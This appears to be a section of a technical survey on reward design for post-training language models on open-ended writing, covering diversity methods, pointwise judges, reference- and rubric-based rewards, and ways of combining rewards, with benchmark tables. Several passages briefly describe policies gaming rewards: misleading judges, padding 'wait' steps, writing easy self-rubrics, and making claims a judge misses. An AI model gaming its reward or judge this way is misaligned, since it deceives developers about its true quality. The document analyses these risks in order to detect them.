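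The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports that, overall, the method increased diversity by 23% and lowered the quality score by 5%. That score comes from a model trained to predict Reddit votes, whose predictions correlate only moderately with the real votes (0.51). Quality also fell when there were at most four stories per prompt, probably because too many winners had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 fixed this but lost some of the diversity. The training used a fixed set of human stories, so the results don't show how the method works when the policy generates its own.

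The method of Li, Zhang and colleagues, called Darling, does use the policy's own responses. A classifier decides which responses in a group mean the same thing, and each response's diversity is the share of the others that differ from it. In a group of four jokes, two of which use the same pun, those two get 2/3 and the other two get 1. Darling multiplies this number by the quality reward. (The quality reward should not be negative, or a duplicate would lose less than an original response.)

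In the three-style example, multiplying the win rate by diversity would keep comic stories from displacing the other styles. With large groups and a classifier that recognizes the styles, the policy would settle at about 44% comic, 32% melancholy and 24% eerie. However, if the classifier treats two comic stories with different plots as distinct, the multiplication won't prevent that displacement.

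The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The first two columns show quality as judged by GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the last shows the number of distinct responses on NoveltyBench, a diversity benchmark.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Creative-writing Elo | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 639 | 4.34 |
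| Darling | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |

DivPO, a form of DPO that pairs diverse good responses with typical bad ones, kept more variety than GRPO but scored lower on quality. Darling scored highest on both variety and quality. It did so again with a 70-billion-parameter model, where it produced 4.26 distinct responses, compared with 2.31 for GRPO. Darling's classifier was trained on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's, so the benchmark isn't a fully independent test of Darling's diversity. The experiment also doesn't show how Darling would work with a comparative judge, because the quality reward came from a scalar model.

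In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and doesn't want to hear the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" all four times. After Darling training, it names three different shops in four attempts, but it justifies every answer even though the user didn't want an explanation.

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) trains for quality and variety together using a determinantal point process, which scores a set of responses by how little they overlap. For two responses with similarity $s$, the score is the determinant $1-s^2$, which is zero if they are identical. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) continues the base model's pretraining on varied creative writing before reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning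 depends on what the base model can already produce.

Methods designed to preserve diversity protect only the kind they measure. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that the variety of emotional arcs and types of opening in stories still collapsed under such training. Its preliminary explanation is that training amplifies preferences hidden in the reward.

### Warning signs during training

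Most of these faults are easy to measure on a fixed set of prompts. There is no correct length or amount of variety, so the useful baseline is the policy's starting version. Each sign of a fault can also have a harmless cause.

| Warning sign | What to measure | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Responses get longer | Median length for each type of prompt, and how often the longer response wins | The way the algorithm averages its loss |
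| Responses praise themselves | Share of the text that comes after the story or answer ends | Prompts that ask for commentary |
| Different prompts get the same opening | Share of responses with the most common first line | A format that the prompts require |
| Responses to one prompt converge | Number of distinct meanings among 16 samples | Fewer wrong or incoherent responses |
| Verdicts change when the order is swapped | Share of pairs with contradictory verdicts | Different responses of equal quality |

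The last sign may appear because a judge has little to choose between when two responses are nearly identical.

Counting different words is a poor test of variety. In the Olmo 3 experiments, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think version's stories became more varied in wording (lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80) but more similar in meaning (semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

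Human readers should also see responses to many different prompts together. If they only compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, they can miss a repeated opening for the same reason the judge does. Listing the first lines of twenty responses in a column would make the repetition obvious.

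## Scores, references and rubrics for open-ended tasks

A comparative judge shows which of two responses is better, but not whether the better one is good. Comparing every pair of responses in a group also takes a lot of computation. To reward open-ended work, developers therefore also have a judge score each response on its own, use a reference response as a guide, or apply a rubric. Any of these methods can be combined with comparisons.

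### One score per response

Hu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *CE-RM* that generative reward models do worse in training than on benchmarks partly because most of them compare pairs of responses. A pointwise judge needs only one call per response, far fewer than comparing every pair but no fewer than comparing each response with a fixed reference.

The main objection to pointwise scores is that "8 out of 10" has no fixed meaning. If a judge scores one story mainly on plot and the next on style, two scores of 8 may measure largely different things. CE-RM's judge therefore writes its criteria from the prompt alone, then scores every response to that prompt against the same list. Hu and colleagues first tested this idea with Qwen3-Max, a large model from Alibaba. The table gives its accuracy in percent on three benchmarks, with the number of responses per prompt in brackets.

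| Criteria | RewardBench (2) | RewardBench 2 (4) | RM-Bench (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit criteria | 90.0 | 76.7 | 79.8 |
| A new list for each response | 90.3 | 78.8 | 81.5 |
| One list for all responses | 90.6 | 79.8 | 83.0 |

The advantage of one list over separate lists grows from 0.3 points with two responses to 1.5 with six. This fits the idea that changing standards distort rankings, though the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

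Reliable pointwise labels are expensive, so Hu and colleagues trained their own 4-billion-parameter judge on about 5,700 preference pairs. For each pair, the judge writes four lists of criteria and uses each list to score both responses twice. Suppose that with one list it gives the better response 7.5 and 6.0, and the worse one 6.5 and 5.0. The better response scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons, so the list earns a reward of 0.75. Each evaluation also earns a reward, equal to the share of the other response's two scores that its own score is correctly above or below.

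Training made the scores more stable. When the model scored the same response four times, writing new criteria each time, the average variance of its scores fell from 1.42 before training to 0.44 after, which is a drop in standard deviation from about 1.2 points to 0.7. A single score is therefore more reliable for comparing responses to the same prompt, but the preference labels don't show whether an 8 for a sonnet is worth as much as an 8 for a wedding speech.

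GRPO only needs scores to be comparable within a group, so this may be enough. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with several pointwise judges and tested the resulting policies on two parts of Arena-Hard v2, which uses a language model as the judge.

| Reward model | Creative writing, groups of 4 | Creative writing, groups of 8 | Hard prompts, groups of 4 | Hard prompts, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
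| None (before training) | 14.4 | 14.4 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| CompassJudger1-32B | 27.1 | 39.4 | 13.4 | 13.6 |
| New criteria for each response | 37.6 | 39.9 | 12.9 | 13.5 |
| CE-RM | 42.9 | 49.1 | 16.3 | 18.2 |
| CE-RM, average of four scores | 48.0 | | 17.6 | |

Sharing criteria clearly helped. Scoring each response four times also helped, but using groups of eight responses, each scored once, worked about as well with half as many scoring calls.

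The experiment included no comparative judge, so it shows that a good pointwise judge beats weaker ones but doesn't show that scores beat comparisons. Comparisons did better than scores in the Writing-RL experiments described earlier, though the pointwise judge there had no reference. An earlier policy did well on the same creative-writing test by misleading judges, so someone should read these policies' stories before trusting the gains.

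### Scores that mean the same on every prompt

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, tie scores to users' reactions, a signal from outside the judge. They took real conversations between people and chatbots and had gpt-oss-120b classify each user's next message. A rejection scores 1, a correction 2, an engaged follow-up 3 and explicit satisfaction 4. They dropped neutral messages, which left about 186,000 examples.

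Their scalar reward model learns to predict the probabilities that the reaction will be above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 2.7. The score is the expected reaction on the four-level scale, so it should mean the same for a poem as for a recipe.

Peng and colleagues tested this on 948 responses from conversations kept out of training. They measured how often a response that pleased its user scored higher than one that displeased a different user with a different request. Their model did considerably better than reward models trained on pairs. But the test labels came from the same source and nearly the same labelling process as their model's training data, which gave it an advantage.

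User reactions are also an imperfect standard. Someone may ask a follow-up question because the answer was unclear, and people often complain when a model rightly refuses a request. Peng and colleagues corrected the labels on 572 unjustified complaints about refusals. With the corrections, the 4-billion-parameter model ranked a justified refusal higher in 90.4% of test pairs, up from 28.5% without them. But its accuracy on harmless requests that should be answered fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

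They then used the 8-billion-parameter version to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with online DPO, pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses to each prompt. The policy's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 62.6%, compared with 60.4% for a policy trained with ArmoRM, a conventional reward model. This is good evidence that training on user feedback can produce a useful reward model. It provides little evidence about the value of scores that are comparable across prompts, because every pair consisted of responses to the same prompt.

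Scores that are comparable across groups could help when every story in a group is bad, but GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, which removes information about the group's overall quality. A developer who trusts the scale could drop groups in which no response scores at least 5, or subtract a fixed 5 instead of the mean.

### References as anchors

Showing the judge a response of known quality can also give its scores a fixed meaning. Tencent guides Hunyuan-TurboS's judge this way, using curated stories.

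A reference can also replace the judge. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, reward a response for making the reference easier to predict. Their measure is based on perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text probable. The method has three steps:

1. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, each with its reasoning.
2. The training program places the reference after each response and measures how probable the model finds it there.
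3. Each response's reward is the share of the other responses after which the reference was less probable.

This is the same win rate as when a judge compares every pair, but without the judge.

A second reward encourages the policy to reconsider its work. The program counts the reasoning steps that contain a phrase such as "wait" or "let me think" and also make the reference more probable. If $n$ steps qualify, the reward is $\tanh(n/\tau)$, where $\tau$ controls how quickly the reward levels off. With $\tau=2$, one step earns 0.46, two earn 0.76 and four earn 0.96. A tiny increase in probability counts as much as a large one, so a policy could still gain by writing "wait" often, because some of those steps would raise the probability by chance.

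Jiang and colleagues describe this reward as objective and recommend it where no verifiable answer exists. It avoids a judge's position bias but depends on having a good reference for each prompt. It may also penalize originality. If the reference is a conventional story about the locksmith, another conventional story will probably make the reference easier to predict than a story told through her invoices would.

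To check the reward, Jiang and colleagues compared its rankings with those of strong language models and found a Kendall correlation of 0.54, which means the two agree on about 77% of pairs if there are no ties. Both this check and the writing benchmarks in the next table rely on the kind of judge that the method is supposed to replace. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, including versions of the policy trained with only one of the two rewards.

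| Training | HelloBench, text completion | HelloBench, guided generation | Creative Writing V3 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.77 | 37.12 | 65.25 | 75.08 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning examples | 38.70 | 41.96 | 71.92 | 76.63 |
| Fine-tuning, then rubric reward | 32.52 | 45.06 | 71.47 | 76.40 |
| Fine-tuning, then reference reward only | 38.92 | 41.63 | 71.29 | 77.15 |
| Fine-tuning, then reconsideration reward only | 33.69 | 46.60 | 68.56 | 77.01 |
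| Fine-tuning, then both OPERA rewards | 38.91 | 49.79 | 72.89 | 78.19 |

Most of the improvement on Creative Writing V3 came from fine-tuning, before either reward was used. Adding the reference reward alone then changed little. The two rewards together added 7.8 points on guided generation and between 0.2 and 1.6 points on the other tests.

OPERA beat the rubric reward on all four tests, but training with the rubric reward made the policy score lower than its fine-tuned starting point on three of them. Either rubrics suit these tasks badly or this rubric reward was a weak example.

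### Rubrics

A rubric divides a vague question, such as whether medical advice is good, into narrower ones that a judge can answer more reliably. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, using a reference answer as a guide. Each rubric has seven or eight criteria on average, labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. If $c_j$ is 1 when the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

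$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_jc_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A rubric with a single criterion, such as "gives 1934 as the year", works as a consistency reward model. Adding criteria extends the same method to tasks with no single correct answer.

Suppose someone asks how to treat a minor burn, and the rubric has the following four criteria, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues use.

| Criterion | Label | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
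|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Says when to see a doctor | Important | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why not to use ice | Optional | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids recommending butter | Pitfall | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

Both replies score $1.9/2.9\approx0.66$, although reply B leaves out the treatment. In a weighted average, meeting enough lesser criteria can make up for failing an essential one. A developer who means "essential" literally should give zero to any response that fails an essential criterion.

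Judging every criterion separately also takes many calls to the judge. With 16 responses and 7.5 criteria, it takes 120 calls, the same as comparing every pair once. Gunjal and colleagues got better results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10. This takes 16 calls and is close to CE-RM's pointwise scoring with shared criteria.

The table compares several ways of training Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The scores are for 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

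| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, no reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Pointwise score | 23.9% |
| Pointwise score, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference added 7.8 points to the plain pointwise score, and using the reference to write a rubric added another 4.2. Much of the gain from reference-based rubrics therefore came from the references themselves. Reference answers were also more useful for judging than for imitation, at least with this small model.

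Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric method beats the score with a reference by 0.3 points, a difference they call significant. That lead is negligible, because in another experiment the score ranged from 31.1% to 34.2% depending on which model wrote the rubrics without a reference. The full-rubric setting also scores 35.9% in one experiment and 37.2% in another, though it appears to be the same in both.

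The labels didn't clearly help either. Removing them raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Using only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%, so the policy benefited from a broad rubric.

HealthBench scores responses with rubrics, which favours a policy trained on them. However, training on rubrics also improved results on multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7% relative to plain pointwise scores. Fiction is harder to score with rubrics, because a story can have a twist, a distinctive narrator and a satisfying ending and still be dull.

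### What makes a rubric useful

A poor rubric can be worse than none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as a judge with different rubrics. They used JudgeBench, which has difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and PPE, a large set of human preferences. The table gives accuracy in percent.

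| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Written from the prompt and sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| Refined, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| Refined, weights corrected for overlap | 73.3 | 73.7 |

The second row seems to contradict the result for CE-RM, whose judge also writes criteria from the prompt alone but scored 73.7% on JudgeBench. The difference may come from how the judge uses the criteria. In the rubrics of Shen and colleagues, each criterion is either met or not met, so two responses that meet the same ones get equal totals. CE-RM's judge scores each criterion and can adjust the result for anything the list missed. Hu and colleagues also trained their judge to write criteria that separate good responses from bad ones.

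Shen and colleagues refine a rubric by testing it on eight sample responses. If more than two meet a criterion, a language model splits it into narrower criteria. "Explains the causes of the war", for example, might become one criterion about the alliances and another about the border dispute. The method then removes duplicates and any criterion that favours a response from a weak model over one from a strong model. This filter removes many mistaken criteria, but it assumes the strong model's response is better, so it would also remove a criterion that rightly rewards the weak model's brevity.

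Overlapping criteria are a problem because they count the same quality twice. Suppose $m$ criteria are equally informative, each with an average signal $\mu$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, and the noise in any two has correlation $\rho$. With equal weights, the quantity that controls the bound on the judge's error rate is

$$\frac{m\mu^2}{\sigma^2\left(1+(m-1)\rho\right)}$$

If the noise is uncorrelated, 20 criteria provide 20 times as much information as one. If the correlation is 0.5, eight criteria provide 1.78 times as much, and 20 provide only 1.90 times as much. Adding criteria therefore helps little unless they measure different things. Shen and colleagues give overlapping criteria less weight, using correlations they can estimate without preference labels.

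They also report that their refined rubrics raised a policy's reward during training by up to 160%, compared with 10–20% for earlier rubrics. The improvements they found on two separate benchmarks are better evidence, because a rising reward could be a sign of reward hacking.

A policy can also write its own rubric before it answers. *Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rewards such a policy for meeting its own criteria, those in a rubric from the training data, or both. The table gives the policy's average score on three instruction-following benchmarks and the accuracy of a separate judge that uses the policy's rubrics.

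| Reward | Instruction following | Judge's accuracy with the policy's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 53.22 | 71.74 |
| Meeting the supplied rubric | 56.81 | 74.55 |
| Meeting its own rubric | 57.17 | 68.13 |
| Meeting both | 57.88 | 73.63 |

An ordinary policy that didn't write rubrics reached 54.01 when trained on the supplied rubrics. The policy rewarded only for meeting its own rubric followed instructions slightly better than the one trained on the supplied rubric, but its rubrics became less useful to a judge. This is a predictable risk, because a policy can meet its own rubric more easily by writing easy criteria. The training rewards rubrics with about ten criteria to prevent very short ones, but ten trivial criteria would still earn that reward.

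### Adding rewards on different scales

The fourteen-line poem about a lighthouse needs two rewards, one for quality and one for the line count. The simplest way to combine them is to add a quality score from 0 to 10 to a line-count check worth 0 or 1. But the quality score can easily outweigh the check. A thirteen-line poem with a quality score of 8 gets a total of 8, which is higher than the 7.5 for a fourteen-line poem with a quality score of 6.5.

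The next table shows the advantages that GRPO would give four poems under different blends.

| Poem | Quality | Line count | Plain sum | Quality divided by 10 | Both standardized | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | Wrong | +1.07 | −0.72 | +0.50 | −0.41 |
| B | 6.5 | Right | +0.53 | +1.03 | +0.83 | +1.03 |
| C | 6.0 | Right | 0 | +0.93 | +0.38 | +0.83 |
| D | 5.5 | Wrong | −1.60 | −1.24 | −1.71 | −1.44 |

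With the plain sum, training most strongly reinforces poem A, which has the wrong number of lines. Dividing quality by 10 fixes this by putting both rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. But the line-count check now dominates, because its rewards are 0 or 1 while the quality rewards lie between 0.55 and 0.80. A reward's influence depends on how much it varies within the group, not on the range it could cover.

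Standardizing each reward within the group, as GRPO normally does with the total, gives both rewards the same spread. Quality and line count then have equal influence, but poem A still gets a positive advantage because it is so much better than the others. No fixed weight is guaranteed to enforce a firm line-count requirement in every group.

### A penalty for broken instructions

The last column of the table follows Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, who calculate a new penalty for each group. They want every response that breaks an instruction to score at least $\gamma$ below the group's mean. If $k$ of the $n$ responses break one, $r_i$ is the quality score of response $i$, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the offenders, the penalty must be at least

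$$\delta=\frac{n\,r_{\max}+n\gamma-\sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

For the four poems, with $\gamma=1$, this is $(32+4-26)/2=5$. Poems A and D fall to 3 and 0.5, and the mean falls to 4, so A is exactly 1 below the mean. The order of B and C doesn't change. If every response breaks an instruction, the formula would divide by zero, so Liao and colleagues discard the group.

They work on Tencent's Hunyuan team, and their penalty gives a formula for the kind of adjustment that *Hunyuan-TurboS* describes without one. The instruction check determines which responses count as undesirable. Their quality scores came from a scalar reward model, but the penalty needs only a number for each response, so it would also work with win rates.

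The table compares rewards for one policy, Qwen2.5-32B. WritingBench and WriteEval measure writing quality, while ComplexBench and IFEval measure how well the policy follows instructions.

| Reward | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 6.14 | 3.93% | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Instruction checks only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 83.94% | 82.77% |
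| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.40% | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| Penalty, without filtering groups | 7.34 | 9.31% | 77.83% | 87.14% |
| Penalty, with filtering | 7.93 | 11.56% | 79.04% | 86.65% |

(The paper's text gives 6.35 instead of 7.05 for the WritingBench score after training on writing quality alone.)

Rewarding only writing quality made the policy worse at following instructions, while rewarding only the checks made its writing worse. Averaging the two rewards kept the gain in writing and returned instruction following to about its starting level. The penalty improved both writing and instruction following. Filtering out groups whose scores were all very high or all very low, along with groups in which every response failed the check, improved the writing further.

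One of the paper's examples is a doctor's reply to a grateful patient, in which the body of the letter must begin and end with specified sentences. The policy trained only on quality wrote a warm letter but left out the required first sentence. The policy trained on the average included both sentences, but the text between them was formulaic.

Human evaluators preferred the penalty-trained policy in 45.5% of comparisons with the quality-only policy and in 33.5% of comparisons with the policy trained on the average. The abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which equals 45.5% plus half of the remaining 54.5%. This calculation would be fair only if all the other comparisons were ties.

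### Rewarding style only when the facts are right

A developer may care more about invented facts in a summary than about its style. In *HARPO*, by Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), a single judge first looks for claims that the source doesn't support. If it finds none, the response gets 1 plus a writing reward based on comparison with a reference. If it finds any, the response gets no writing reward and loses points in proportion to the length of the unsupported text. For example, a 200-word summary with 10 unsupported words gets −0.05.

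Researchers at Huawei trained Qwen3-4B with different rewards. The first two columns give the percentage of responses with unsupported claims, so lower is better.

| Reward | Summaries | Answers from documents | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.34 | 3.29 | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.72 | 0.98 | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| Writing only | 24.31 | 2.66 | 43.35 | 11.45 |
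| Average of the two | 3.73 | 0.90 | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| HARPO | 1.08 | 1.02 | 27.54 | 12.35 |

Training only for writing produced the best creative-writing score by far, but nearly a quarter of the resulting policy's summaries contained unsupported claims. HARPO scored about the same as the average on creative writing, but its summaries contained far fewer unsupported claims and it scored much higher on hard prompts.

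HARPO's advantage may not come from its reward, because the order of the training data also mattered. HARPO starts with mostly creative prompts and gradually moves to factual ones. When the researchers mixed the prompts at random, 4.09% of summaries had unsupported claims and the creative-writing score was 23.65, both slightly worse than for the policy trained on the average. If that policy was also trained on prompts in random order, HARPO's advantage came from the schedule. The paper doesn't make clear which order that policy used, and each result comes from a single run.

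The same judge supplied the rewards and counted the unsupported claims. It caught only 61% of the summaries that human labellers had marked as containing such claims, so the true rates are probably higher than those in the table. A policy trained against this judge could also learn to make the kinds of claim that the judge misses.
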